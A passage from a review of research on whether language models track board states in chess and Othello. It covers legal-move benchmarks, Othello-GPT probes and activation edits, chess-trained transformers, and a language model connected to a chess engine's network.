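GPT-5 with reasoning got 97% of the structural questions right. Even if all its errors had fallen on the 300 questions that require updating a position, it would still have got nearly 90% of them right. This is good evidence that GPT-5 knows the ordinary rules and can apply a short run of moves to a board. It is weaker evidence about long games, because 15 single moves are only seven or eight by each side, and the model starts from a written position.

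Scores were much lower in the categories that depend on playing strength:

- For short tactics, where the model must find the best move in a puzzle, the average over all runs was 17.4%.
- For position judgment, where it picks the engine's evaluation from five options, GPT-5 with reasoning scored 40%. Guessing would give 20%.

As with Epoch AI's puzzles, low scores here don't show ignorance of the rules, and high puzzle scores are only weak evidence that a model knows them. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) describes KinGPT, a small network (25 million parameters) that can only do chess puzzles. On a large sample of beginner-level puzzles, it outperformed recent open language models that had special chess training.

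GPT-5 scored 79.3% across all five categories with reasoning and 44.0% without it. Among the models that Wen and colleagues ran both ways, reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.7 percentage points. Even with reasoning, GPT-5 sometimes put a knight on the wrong square or invented a piece, and then reasoned from the wrong board to an illegal move. Performance improved significantly when the researchers added a plain list of the pieces and their squares to the prompt. The FEN string already contains everything in that list, so some of the failures came from reading the notation. Decoding a row of letters and digits is a separate skill from knowing how a knight moves, so difficulty with the notation is, in Millière and Rathkopf's terms, a genuine obstacle to performance.

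### Chess with the pieces moved

A model may do well on ordinary positions because it has seen similar ones. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried to rule this out in *Reasoning or Reciting?* by swapping the knights and bishops in the starting position and asking whether a four-move opening was legal. In normal chess White can begin with Nf3, since a knight on g1 reaches that square. After the swap the knight starts on f1, so Nf3 is illegal and Ng3 is legal. A model that had memorised the usual opening moves would misjudge both, while one that applied the rules to the new board should do about as well as it does in normal chess.

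Half of the 400 openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4, allowed to reason step by step, scored 87.8% on normal chess and 53.6% when the knights and bishops swapped starting positions. It had understood the instruction, because it correctly answered every question about where those pieces now stood. GPT-3.5, an early version of Claude and Google's PaLM-2 also scored near 50% after the swap, but they had scored at most about 60% on normal chess, which was already close to guessing.

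This is strong evidence that GPT-4 depended on familiar openings, but weaker evidence that it could not have applied the rules with some help. Wu and colleagues also tested two-digit addition in base 9, where GPT-4 got 38.6% of the sums right with no examples and 88.4% after 16 worked examples. They tried worked examples only for arithmetic, so it is unknown how much they would have helped with the swapped pieces. They think one model can both reason and recite.

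The swapped position is one of the starting positions of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) extends the idea to full games of Chess960, though the player is a transformer trained on chess rather than a general-purpose model.

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested general-purpose models on three sets of chess positions, each less familiar than the last. The first set has 500 openings that each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The second has 500 positions reached by ten random legal moves on each side, and the third has 500 made by placing the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random on the board. The models received each position as a FEN string and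 had to name the best move. Because the rules are the same in all three sets, a model that applies them should make illegal moves at a similar rate in each. A model that relies on familiar patterns should make more illegal moves as the positions become less familiar.

With reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, the illegal-move rates were:

| Type of position | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
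|---|---:|---:|
| Well-known opening | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Ten random moves by each side | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Scattered pieces | 51.6% | 72.0% |

Older models gave illegal moves more often overall. GPT-3.5 did so in 74.7% of the 1,500 positions, GPT-4o in 41.5%, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in 33.8%. But in positions with scattered pieces, all three gave illegal moves at least 70% of the time.

This is about the best behavioural evidence that the models rely on familiar patterns, but it has complications. Pleiss and colleagues counted unparseable answers as illegal moves, and these made up 14.4% of Claude's answers, nearly half of its illegal total. The overall pattern held when they scored the same answers in UCI notation, and Gemini gave almost no unparseable answers. A harder problem is that the scattered positions differ from normal ones in more than familiarity. They probably leave the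 king in check far more often, and a player in check has few legal moves. The researchers acknowledge confounds of this sort and suggest matching positions by the number of legal moves.

They also ran GPT-5 at moderate reasoning effort. They scored each move by how much it worsened the player's position according to Stockfish, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000 points. GPT-5 lost an average of 299 points per move in the scattered positions, so at most 30% of its moves were illegal, compared with at least 70% at minimal effort.

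Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless conclude that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because each extra 1,000 tokens of reasoning brought a smaller percentage improvement in strange positions than in familiar ones. GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens per scattered position and 3,400 per opening. But a model calculating slowly from the rules would also show this pattern, since it has more to work out when memory supplies no shortcut. Better recall also can't easily explain the large drop in illegal moves in positions that almost certainly appear in no game record. The results fit at least as well with a model that knows the rules but can't apply them fully in one forward pass. The researchers did not run Gemini or Claude with more reasoning, so the table shows those two models at their weakest.

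### Rotated, reflected and recoloured boards

A coherent world model of chess should also give matching answers for positions equivalent by symmetry. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) had six models evaluate a position and then a transformed version of it. The models were GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2 Turbo. Only Gemini reasoned before answering.

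One transformation rotates the board by 180 degrees. The researchers removed the pawns first, because pawns move in only one direction. The rotation reverses the part of the FEN string that records the pieces, so `4k3/8/8/8/8/8/8/R3K3` from the earlier example becomes `3K3R/8/8/8/8/8/8/3k4`. White is still just as far ahead, so a model that evaluates the position itself should give the same score. A model that relies on how such strings usually look may give a different score, because White's pieces now come first in the string, where Black's normally appear.

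All six models failed. The two scores were within three pawns of each other in only 1.6% to 10.6% of the 500 pairs, depending on the model. Many answers contained a claim that the rotated position was illegal instead of a score, and 818 of them included the claim that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour. These models had misread the string before evaluating the position, as GPT-5 sometimes did in *ChessQA*.

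The positions were odd even before rotation, and rotation made castling impossible in 223 of the pairs. But oddness alone can't account for the failures, because the models gave no score for 355 of the positions before rotation and 1,367 after it.

Milder changes caused less inconsistency. When Hu and colleagues reflected the board from left to right, which leaves each side's pieces at their usual end, GPT-5.1 gave consistent scores for 73.2% of the pairs. When they described the same position in English instead of FEN, it did so for 97.4%. Swapping the colours, including whose turn it is, and flipping the board from top to bottom should reverse the sign of the score, but GPT-5.1 was off by an average of about two pawns. So the models evaluate some equivalent positions consistently, and are least consistent when the FEN string looks least like one from an ordinary game.

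The researchers also showed the models 500 impossible positions, such as boards with two white kings. GPT-5.1 rejected 90.0% of them and DeepSeek Chat 44.2%. A high rejection rate means little unless the model also accepts legal positions, and in the rotation test several of these models often did not.

Gemini's failure on rotated boards shows that reasoning doesn't guarantee consistency, although the model tested was a small one from 2025 and sometimes ran out of tokens before answering. Repeating the test with the strongest reasoning models of late 2026 would be more informative.

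### Working backwards

*RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on another unfamiliar kind of chess problem, retrograde analysis, in which the solver sees a position and has to work out how the game reached it. The model had two attempts at each of 12 problems. At high effort, it found the required answer in 2 of 24 attempts without tools and in 6 of 24 when it could run code. These rates understate its general ability, because Pricope chose most of the problems partly because the model had failed them before. In an earlier round of 58 problems, it solved 11 in both of its attempts.

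The errors differ from illegal moves such as a queen jumping over a knight. One problem required a game of exactly 45 single moves that ends in a given position. GPT-6 Astra, with code available, constructed a legal game of 47 and then argued that 45 was impossible because a pawn on g6 blocked a bishop's path. In the known solution, the bishop passes through g6 before the pawn gets there. The model was right that a bishop can't jump over a pawn, but it wrongly assumed that the pawn had to move first.

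## Othello networks and the board found inside them

Since a model's answers alone can't show whether it represents the board, researchers have also looked for a representation in its activations. The best-known attempt used a small network trained on Othello, a simpler game than chess.

Othello is a two-player game played on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Two discs of each colour start in the centre, and Black moves first. Each new disc must go on an empty square and trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour. A player who can't trap anything misses a turn.

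The record of a game lists only the squares where the players placed discs, for instance F5 F6 E6 F4, and not the flips. In this opening, White's disc on F4 flips the one Black placed on F5. By then the disc on E5, which was there at the start, has changed colour three times, though E5 never appears in the record. The legal next moves depend on all these colours.

### A network trained on moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on such records and called it Othello-GPT. Three of them later wrote the definition of a learned world model given earlier. Each of the network's eight layers computes a vector of 512 numbers for each move. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty. The tokens are arbitrary numbers, so nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4, or that there is a board. The training data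 were 20 million games in which a program picked every move at random from the legal ones. The network's only task was to predict the next move.

In games it had not seen, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a copy without any games that began with C4, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time in games it could not have memorised.

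Checking only a network's top choice is a lenient test, because the network can rank a legal move first and still give some probability to illegal ones. Cao, Hindupur and Ba's *From States to Dynamics* (2026) measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves. This total rises as the game goes on and reaches 7.1% at move 58, near the end.

### Reading a square from the activations

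To find out whether the network computes the board, Li and colleagues trained probes. For a single square, say E5, the procedure is as follows:

1. Stop a game after some move and have an ordinary program work out whether E5 is black, white or empty.
2. Run the network on the same moves and record its activations at one layer for the latest move. This gives a vector *x* of 512 numbers.
3. Collect many such pairs and adjust the probe's weights until it predicts the state of E5 from *x* as well as it can. The network's own weights stay fixed.
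4. Test the probe on pairs kept out of its training. Li and colleagues kept back a fifth.

They trained 64 probes in this way, one per square, for each layer. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

*p*(*x*) = softmax(*Wx*)

*W* is a table with three rows of 512 weights, one row each for black, white and empty. Multiplying each number in *x* by the matching weight in a row and adding the results gives a score for that state, and the softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities. A linear probe can add up evidence but can't apply a condition such as "count this number as evidence for black only if that one is positive". A two-layer probe can, using the formula *p*(*x*) = softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

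On the trained network, the linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% they got wrong on an untrained network with random weights. The two-layer probes got only 1.7% wrong at the seventh layer of the trained network, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of the untrained one. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about half the time.

### Whether the probe does the work itself

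The two-layer probes may have been complex enough to work out the board themselves. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already devised a test for this risk. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from an early language network called ELMo. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set and trained the probes to predict that label. The random labels have no connection to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they subtract its score from the score on the real task to get the probe's selectivity:

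| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the more complex one could have got most of its score by memorising. That probe has the same design as the successful Othello probes.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are an odd test for language because the best possible model for one is a pure memoriser. Belinkov (2021) adds in *Probing Classifiers* that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to extend them beyond that. This uncertainty applies to Othello, where the state of a square depends on the whole game.

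Li and colleagues relied on the untrained network instead. Its random weights preserve some information about the moves, so probes on it beat guessing, but probes identical to those used on the trained network fell far short of recovering the full board. Training must therefore have made a large difference. It is less certain what training added, since a trained network might only store the moves in a form that is easier for a probe to use.

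*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measures how much of the board can be predicted without computing any flips. Ordinary classifiers, given a summary of which player had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, got 80% of squares right. A linear probe for black, white and empty got only 74% from Othello-GPT's activations, so its score is no evidence that the network computes flips. A two-layer probe got 89%, which is 45% of the way from the classifiers' score to a perfect one. The original probes had much more training data than Garg's and got 98.3%, which is further above the classifiers' 80%.

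### Mine and yours

A linear probe can recover the board from Othello-GPT if each square is labelled relative to the player about to move. Earlier linear probes had failed with the labels "black, white, empty", which suggested that the network stored the board in some complicated way. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the network and the linear formula but changed the labels to "mine, yours, empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. Accuracy at the best layer rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, higher than any two-layer probe had reached with the old labels.

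The new labels suit the task because Othello-GPT has to predict moves for both players. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, point out that the rules refer only to a player's own discs and the opponent's. If every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other player, the legal moves would be the same. A network that codes discs as mine and yours can therefore use one procedure for both players, without needing the second procedure or conversion step that black and white labels would require.

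This also explains why the old linear probes failed. Suppose some combination of the activations is positive when the disc on E5 is mine and negative when it is yours. A black disc then gives a positive number on Black's turns and a negative one on White's. A linear probe can't recover the disc's colour from that number, but a two-layer probe can combine it with information about whose turn it is. The linear probe's 75% is about what it would score if it always recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest.

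The better labels also remove most of the worry about powerful probes. A linear probe can compute very little on its own, yet Garg found that with these labels it closed 92% of the gap between the no-flip baseline and a perfect score. The activations must therefore encode the flips in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

Nanda and colleagues found that some of the network's attention heads, which carry information from earlier moves to later ones, attend only to every other move, and so to one player's moves. Whether a square is empty can be read from the network with 98.9% accuracy after the first set of attention heads, because a square is occupied once its name appears in the record. The colours of the discs take longer to compute, and accuracy for the whole board improves over several layers.

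A linear probe can read this board nearly perfectly, although the first published evidence suggested that none could. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a representation, since the researchers may have labelled the state in a way that is natural for people but doesn't match how the network encodes it.

### Changing a disc and watching the moves

A high probe score doesn't show that the network uses the board. Belinkov cites experiments in which probes could read a property from a network even though the property was useless for the network's task. To test whether the network uses the board, researchers change its internal representation of the board and check whether its predicted moves change.

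After the opening move F5, for example, White has a disc on D4, and Black has discs on D5, E4, E5 and F5. White's legal moves are D6, F4 and F6. If the disc on E5 were white, the legal moves would be C5, D6, E3, F4 and G5. White could no longer play F6, since there would be no black disc to trap between it and D4, but could now play C5, E3 or G5, each of which would trap a black disc between it and E5.

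To make this change inside the network, Nanda and colleagues' method uses the probe's own weights. White is about to move, so E5 has to change from "yours" to "mine". Let *w* be the probe's row of weights for "mine" on E5. At each layer, the edit replaces the activations *x* with

*x*′ = *x* + *αw*,

where *α* sets the strength of the push. The moves in the input stay the same. If the network uses this representation of the board, its predictions should drop F6 and add C5, E3 and G5. If the representation is an unused by-product, they should stay as they were.

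Nanda and colleagues ran 1,000 tests of this kind. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc worked even better, reducing the average from 2.73 to 0.02. Li and colleagues had already got a similar result with a more laborious method. They adjusted the activations little by little until the two-layer probe's output matched the new board, then repeated this at each later layer because the network tended to restore the original disc.

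Li and colleagues' method also worked on boards that no legal game can produce. The board in the example is one of these, because Black's move to F5 always flips E5. No memorised game could supply the right moves for such a board, so the network must be deriving them from the edited state, by a procedure that also covers positions outside its training data.

*MetaOthello* (2026) repeated the intervention on networks trained on more than one variant of the rules. Vectors from a probe for one variant worked nearly as well when the network was playing another. The paper also cautions that editing every layer, which gives the strongest effect, may push the activations further than necessary.

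Nanda and colleagues could also read from the network which discs the latest move had flipped, and subtracting the vector for "flipped" reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes can tell legal moves from illegal ones. The probes also distinguish between an occupied square, a move that traps nothing and a move that only the opponent could make, but Cao and colleagues did not test whether the network uses this information. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the usual account, that the network first updates its internal board and then derives the legal moves from it, though other researchers argue that it does so with a large collection of separate heuristics.

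### Boards that a network holds but doesn't use

Hazineh and colleagues edited the network's representation of the board one layer at a time, which shows where the network uses it. Their edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect, although probes recovered the board there with 99.5% accuracy. The network apparently no longer uses the representation in those layers, which a probe alone would not have shown.

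They also trained smaller networks. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, chose legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read much of the board from one-layer networks too, but editing that board did not change their choices in the way a different board should. The only step after the single layer turns activations into a score for each move, so no further layer can use a board that appears there. A network can therefore reach a 95% legal-move rate without a causal representation of the board, at least in random games of Othello. A network with four layers and one head gave results similar to the full-size one.

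Even the full network may not always depend on the board. Nanda and colleagues checked at which layer the board and the legal moves first became fully correct. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, more often towards the end of the game. Late in a game most empty squares are surrounded by discs and likely to be legal, so a shortcut may often be enough. But editing the network's internal board after move 30 still changed the predictions correctly, with errors falling from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use both the shortcut and the board.

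### Human games and other architectures

Li and colleagues trained a second network on four fifths of about 140,000 championship games between people. It did worse than the first. Its top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best two-layer probes got 9.4% of squares wrong. The vectors for individual squares were still informative, but they showed the board less clearly. Cao and colleagues relay a later finding that this network fails as a coherent world model, because it may predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board.

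Two differences could account for this. The second network was trained on less than a hundredth as much data, and its task was to predict an expert's move, which requires judging which legal moves are good. Li and colleagues found signs of the difference in task. They flipped squares one by one on the board represented inside each network and recorded how the probability of the network's predicted move changed. In the network trained on random games, almost only the squares that made the move legal affected this probability, while many more squares did in the network trained on expert games.

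*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) suggests that the amount of training data affects how often a network predicts illegal moves. Yuan and Søgaard trained GPT-2, a language-model design from 2019, from scratch on different numbers of games. After training on all the human games, 5.6% of its predicted moves were illegal. The figure was 13.6% after training on 200,000 random games, and below 0.1% after training on the full set of more than 20 million. The comparison between human and random games is rough, because each network was tested on the kind of games it was trained on, and human games resemble each other more. But it gives no reason to think that human games are worse training data than the same number of random ones, at least for learning which moves are legal.

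Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on records of Othello moves, mainly to test whether the Othello result depends on one model design. The models were GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the rate rose to 2.8% to 6.2%, and for models trained on all the human games it was 22% to 37%. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello.

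Yuan and Søgaard took the activations of two models for the same games, looked for a rotation that aligned one set with the other, and measured how similar the aligned vectors were. They did not use board probes or interventions. Similarity reached 97% for some pairs, which they consider "considerably stronger evidence" for a world model than the earlier experiments provided.

That is hard to accept, because high similarity means only that two models learned something alike, which could be the board or simpler facts such as which square the last move filled. The models in this comparison had also seen only 20,000 games each, after which BART and Mistral, the pair that reached 97% on random games, still predicted illegal moves about a third of the time. They therefore did not share an accurate board that they used to choose legal moves. The study does establish that several architectures can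 learn to play legally from move records alone, but the evidence for a board inside the network still comes from the smaller experiments of Li, Nanda, Hazineh and their colleagues.

### How far the result reaches

Those experiments refute one general claim, that training on next-token prediction can only produce surface statistics. Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of squares, and it developed a representation of the board that researchers can read with a weighted sum and edit with predictable results. This representation passes the strict test set out earlier for a causal state representation.

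The board representation inside an Othello network is still not what Marcus means by a world model. Researchers can identify a direction in the activations for the square E5, which is closer to a database entry than he allows for. But the network recomputes the position from all the moves so far at every turn, within its eight layers, rather than keeping one board and updating it, and the result becomes less accurate late in the game.

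The experiment also strongly favored learning the board. Othello-GPT trained on 20 million random games, where the only thing to predict is which moves are legal, and that depends entirely on the position. The result therefore can't rebut Kreinin's objection that tracking the pieces would hardly help a general-purpose model.

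## Chess networks and the board found inside them

Chess is a harder test than Othello. Its six kinds of pieces move differently, and the record of a game need not name the piece that moves. Researchers can also train networks on millions of games between people who were trying to win, so a network has more to predict than which moves are legal. The earliest experiment described here recovered the board position from a network without examining its activations.

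### Stopping halfway through a move

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained transformers from scratch on games in UCI notation. Each square name is one token, so the network receives the move f1b5 as f1 followed by b5. An experimenter can therefore stop between the two:

`e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1`

The next token should be a destination for the piece on f1. That piece is a white bishop, though this isn't in the record, and it can legally move to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the network outputs g1, it has probably misidentified the piece, since bishops don't move sideways. If it outputs g2, it has probably failed to account for the white pawn there.

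To ask where a particular kind of piece stands, the researchers trained further networks on records that had a piece letter before a random 15% or 25% of the moves. They then gave these networks a game without letters, followed by a single letter such as N for knight. In the example, f3 and b1 are both correct. The test used 1,000 positions, each 51 to 100 single moves into a game:

| Training games | Legal destination, for the piece the player moved | Legal destination, for another movable piece | Correct square for a named kind of piece |
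|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% | 91.3% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 98.2% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 100.0% |

More training data reduced some errors much more than others. After 15,000 games, the network gave a destination that the piece could not reach even on an empty board in 168 of the 1,000 positions. After 200,000 games, it did so once. Moves through or onto an occupied square fell only from 48 to 10, and moves that left the player's own king in check fell from 40 to 12. A network can identify the piece on a square from that piece's moves alone, but a blocked line or a check depends on several pieces at once. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the networks may avoid blocked lines and checks by imitating their training games, without learning a general method. In 26 cases, the king was in check and the player answered with another piece. The best-trained network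 gave a destination that left the king in check in 7 of them.

The researchers also trained a version that could attend to only the last 50 tokens, or 25 single moves. A network that carried a complete board from move to move should lose little from this limit, because the current position contains nearly everything that matters for the next move. But with 50,000 training games, the share of legal answers fell from 92.9% to 86.0%. The full network probably recomputes part of the position from old moves, much as Othello-GPT does.

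### A network that reads games letter by letter

The Othello network trained on human games had a less accurate internal board than the one trained on random games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human-game network had too few games to learn from, and trained two chess networks on 16 million Lichess games, about 120 times as many. One has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 50 million. Both read PGN text one character at a time, so "Nf3" is three tokens, and are trained only to predict the next character.

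The smaller network made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%. Against Stockfish's weakest setting, which Karvonen puts at a rating of about 1300, they scored 46% and 64%, counting draws as half a win. By the tenth turn, none of the 100 games sampled matched any game in the training data, so the networks weren't replaying complete games from memory.

Karvonen then trained linear probes to sort each square into one of 13 classes, six kinds of piece for each side plus "empty". As in the Othello work, the probes labelled pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. On games outside the training data, the best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly for the larger network and 99.1% for the smaller one.

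Probes on untrained networks, whose weights are random, got about 75%. A probe can get many squares right from little more than how far the game has gone, because at least half the squares are always empty and, early in a game, most pieces still stand where they started. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024), a later study of the smaller network, left out empty squares and pieces on their starting squares. It used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a probe misses pieces or reports pieces that aren't there. Linear probes scored 0.98 on the trained network and 0.26 on an untrained one.

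An accuracy of 99.6% per square means about one wrong square for every four boards, compared with about 16 on every board for the untrained network. If the errors were independent, the probes would recover the whole board about 77% of the time. The network can still play legally 99.8% of the time because one wrong square seldom affects whether its chosen move is legal, and some of the errors may come from the probe rather than the network.

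### Erasing a pawn

To test whether the network uses this board, Karvonen removed pieces from it. Suppose the network is about to move a white pawn from c2 to c3. The probe for c2 has a vector for "my pawn", and the intervention subtracts a multiple of that vector from the activations at several layers. The move list is unchanged, so it still implies a pawn on c2. If the network relies on the board in its activations, it should now output moves that would be legal without the pawn.

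Karvonen did this in 5,000 positions, each time removing a piece that the network intended to move, and sampled five moves per position. For the larger network, the shares of legal moves were:

| Activations | On the real board | On the board without the piece |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| Edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The unedited network scores 40.5% on the altered board because it often tries to move the missing piece, but some of its sampled moves use other pieces and remain legal. The edit raises this figure to 92.0%.

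Besides discouraging moves by the c2 pawn, the edit changed what other pieces could do, as removing a pawn from a real board would. Discouraging the pawn's moves would alone explain much of the rise in legal moves on the altered board, but not the fall on the real board, where 14.6% of the edited network's moves were illegal. At most 8.0% were illegal on the altered board, so at least 6.6% of all the moves were legal only if the piece was gone. Karvonen gives the example of a queen moving from d3 to c2, which is impossible while White's own pawn is there.

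The result is less clean than in Othello. Erasing the c2 pawn also made the other pawns fainter in the probe's reading of the board, and 8% of the moves were still illegal. Choosing the edit's strength separately for each move raised the legal share to about 98%. This is an upper limit, because the search looked for strengths that produced legal moves.

The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. In the smaller network, editing one middle layer made 85.5% of moves legal on the altered board, nearly as many as editing several. Editing the last layer made only 42.5% legal, about the same as the 41.0% without any edit. This complicates a contrary finding by Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, that the board their probes read had little causal role in most of the 24 chess networks they trained. Their probes read the last layer,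 where Karvonen's smaller network no longer seems to use the board either.

### Playing like the players in the record

Knowing how good the players are helps in predicting moves in a human game. Karvonen trained another linear probe to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050, using activations from turns 25 to 35. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network, compared with 69.3% on an untrained one. The training text contained moves but no ratings, so the network must have estimated skill from the moves.

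To find out whether this estimate affects the network's moves, Karvonen averaged the activations from 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average from 2,000 games by weak players, and used the difference as a "high skill" vector. Adding the vector should make the network play as if the game were between strong players, and subtracting it should do the opposite. These are the larger network's scores over 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest setting:

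| Start of the game | Unedited | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The network did 53 percentage points worse after the 20 random moves, and the vector restored half of that loss. From the standard position, the vector added less than three points, so it isn't a general boost to the network's play. Random moves probably look like those of very weak players, and the network continues in their style. The skill probe supports this explanation, since it classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low skill.

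GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct solved fewer puzzles after Carlini's absurd games, and imitation accounts for a large part of a similar drop in Karvonen's network. Karvonen's result can't settle what happened in a different network, but it makes the drop in GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct much weaker evidence that the model had lost track of the position. It doesn't weaken the evidence from illegal moves, because Karvonen chose edits that kept more than 98% of moves legal even when they made the network play badly.

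The other half of the loss could have several causes. The vector is a crude tool, positions after random moves are unfamiliar, and the network's board may be less accurate in them. Karvonen measured the probes' near-perfect accuracy only on human games, and there is some reason to expect it to be lower on random ones. Walker and Lyons trained networks directly to output the full position after every move. Accuracy on human games had largely levelled off by 18 million parameters, but on random games of the same length, network designs still differed clearly in accuracy at about 43 million.

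### Finding pieces without telling the network what to look for

A probe can find only what its labels describe. Karvonen and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which can find structure without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large collection of vectors, called features, and rebuilds each activation vector by adding up a few of them. Researchers then examine when each feature is active. The team trained more than 500 autoencoders on the smaller chess network and found features for facts such as "a knight of the player to move is on f3" and "a rook is threatening a queen".

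To measure how much of the board these features capture, the researchers took 1,000 games and kept every feature that, when active, correctly indicated a particular piece on a particular square at least 95% of the time. They then used only those features to reconstruct boards from another 1,000 games. The best autoencoder had an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.98 for linear probes and 0.01 for an autoencoder on a network with random weights. The researchers used labels to match features to squares, but not to create the features, so the board is a prominent part of what the network computes and can be detected without a purpose-built probe.

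The same study tested facts that depend on several pieces. Linear probes on the trained network scored:

- 1.00 for whether the player to move is in check
- 0.96 for which squares the opponent threatens
- 0.92 for which squares the player can legally move to
- 0.68 for forks, in which one piece attacks two valuable ones
- 0.67 for pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing its king

The weak result for pins could help explain some illegal moves, because a network that fails to detect a pin may move the pinned piece illegally. Three of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's eight ordinary illegal moves in Acher's games were of this kind. But the Othello work showed that a linear probe can fail because it uses the wrong labels, and Karvonen and colleagues say further experiments are needed to determine whether the network represents pins in some other way. The network might also detect a pin only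 when it evaluates a move by the pinned piece, without representing pins in advance.

### How far this carries to general-purpose models

Karvonen's networks show that learning to predict human moves can be enough for a transformer to develop an internal representation of the board and use it. This goes further than the Othello result, because the networks also had to predict which legal moves people would choose. But they were trained only on chess, so Kreinin's objection about general-purpose models still applies. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct has a similar legal-move rate, which makes a similar mechanism plausible, but outside researchers can't examine its activations because OpenAI has not published its weights.

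*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) describes training small general-purpose models, such as Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on chess by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries moves and is rewarded for good ones. Even with the position given in FEN, the models learned nothing meaningful unless the prompt also listed the legal moves. The paper treats this as evidence that language models have little internal knowledge of chess. That may be true of these models, but reinforcement learning can only reward moves that a model already produces. A model whose attempts are mostly illegal gets little to learn from, even if its activations contain knowledge of chess.

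Queen, a chess model from Princeton, gets its knowledge of the board from another network. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a small general-purpose language model, SmolLM3, to the neural network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine's network receives the position in FEN. Added layers let the language model use that network's activations, which have a separate vector for each square. The researchers trained these connections on questions about which pieces stand on a given line, which moves are legal, and where the pieces would be after up to eight moves. They then trained the model on example chess explanations, and after that for seven more rounds on improved versions of its own analysis. Queen's final rating is 2697 on the Lichess scale, close to the median grandmaster's 2730.

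Without the engine's network, the rating was 514, but these two figures come from different stages of training. Bhaskar and colleagues tested the version without the engine's network before the seven rounds of improvement, when the normal version was rated 1782. Their method also gave a rating of 514 to another model that lost all 32 of its games, so 514 is the bottom of the scale. On tactical puzzles, the version without the engine's network avoided a serious mistake on its first move 9.7% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the normal version.

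The weaker version received the complete position as a list of pieces and squares, so losing track of the board can't explain its poor play. It lacked the engine's knowledge of which moves are good. A third version had the engine's network but not the training on questions. It also got 514, and avoided a serious mistake in only 1.3% of the puzzles. This version had a detailed representation of the position throughout, but the language model had not learned to use it. Queen therefore shows that a language model can use a board that another network supplies, but not that it would develop one from ordinary text.

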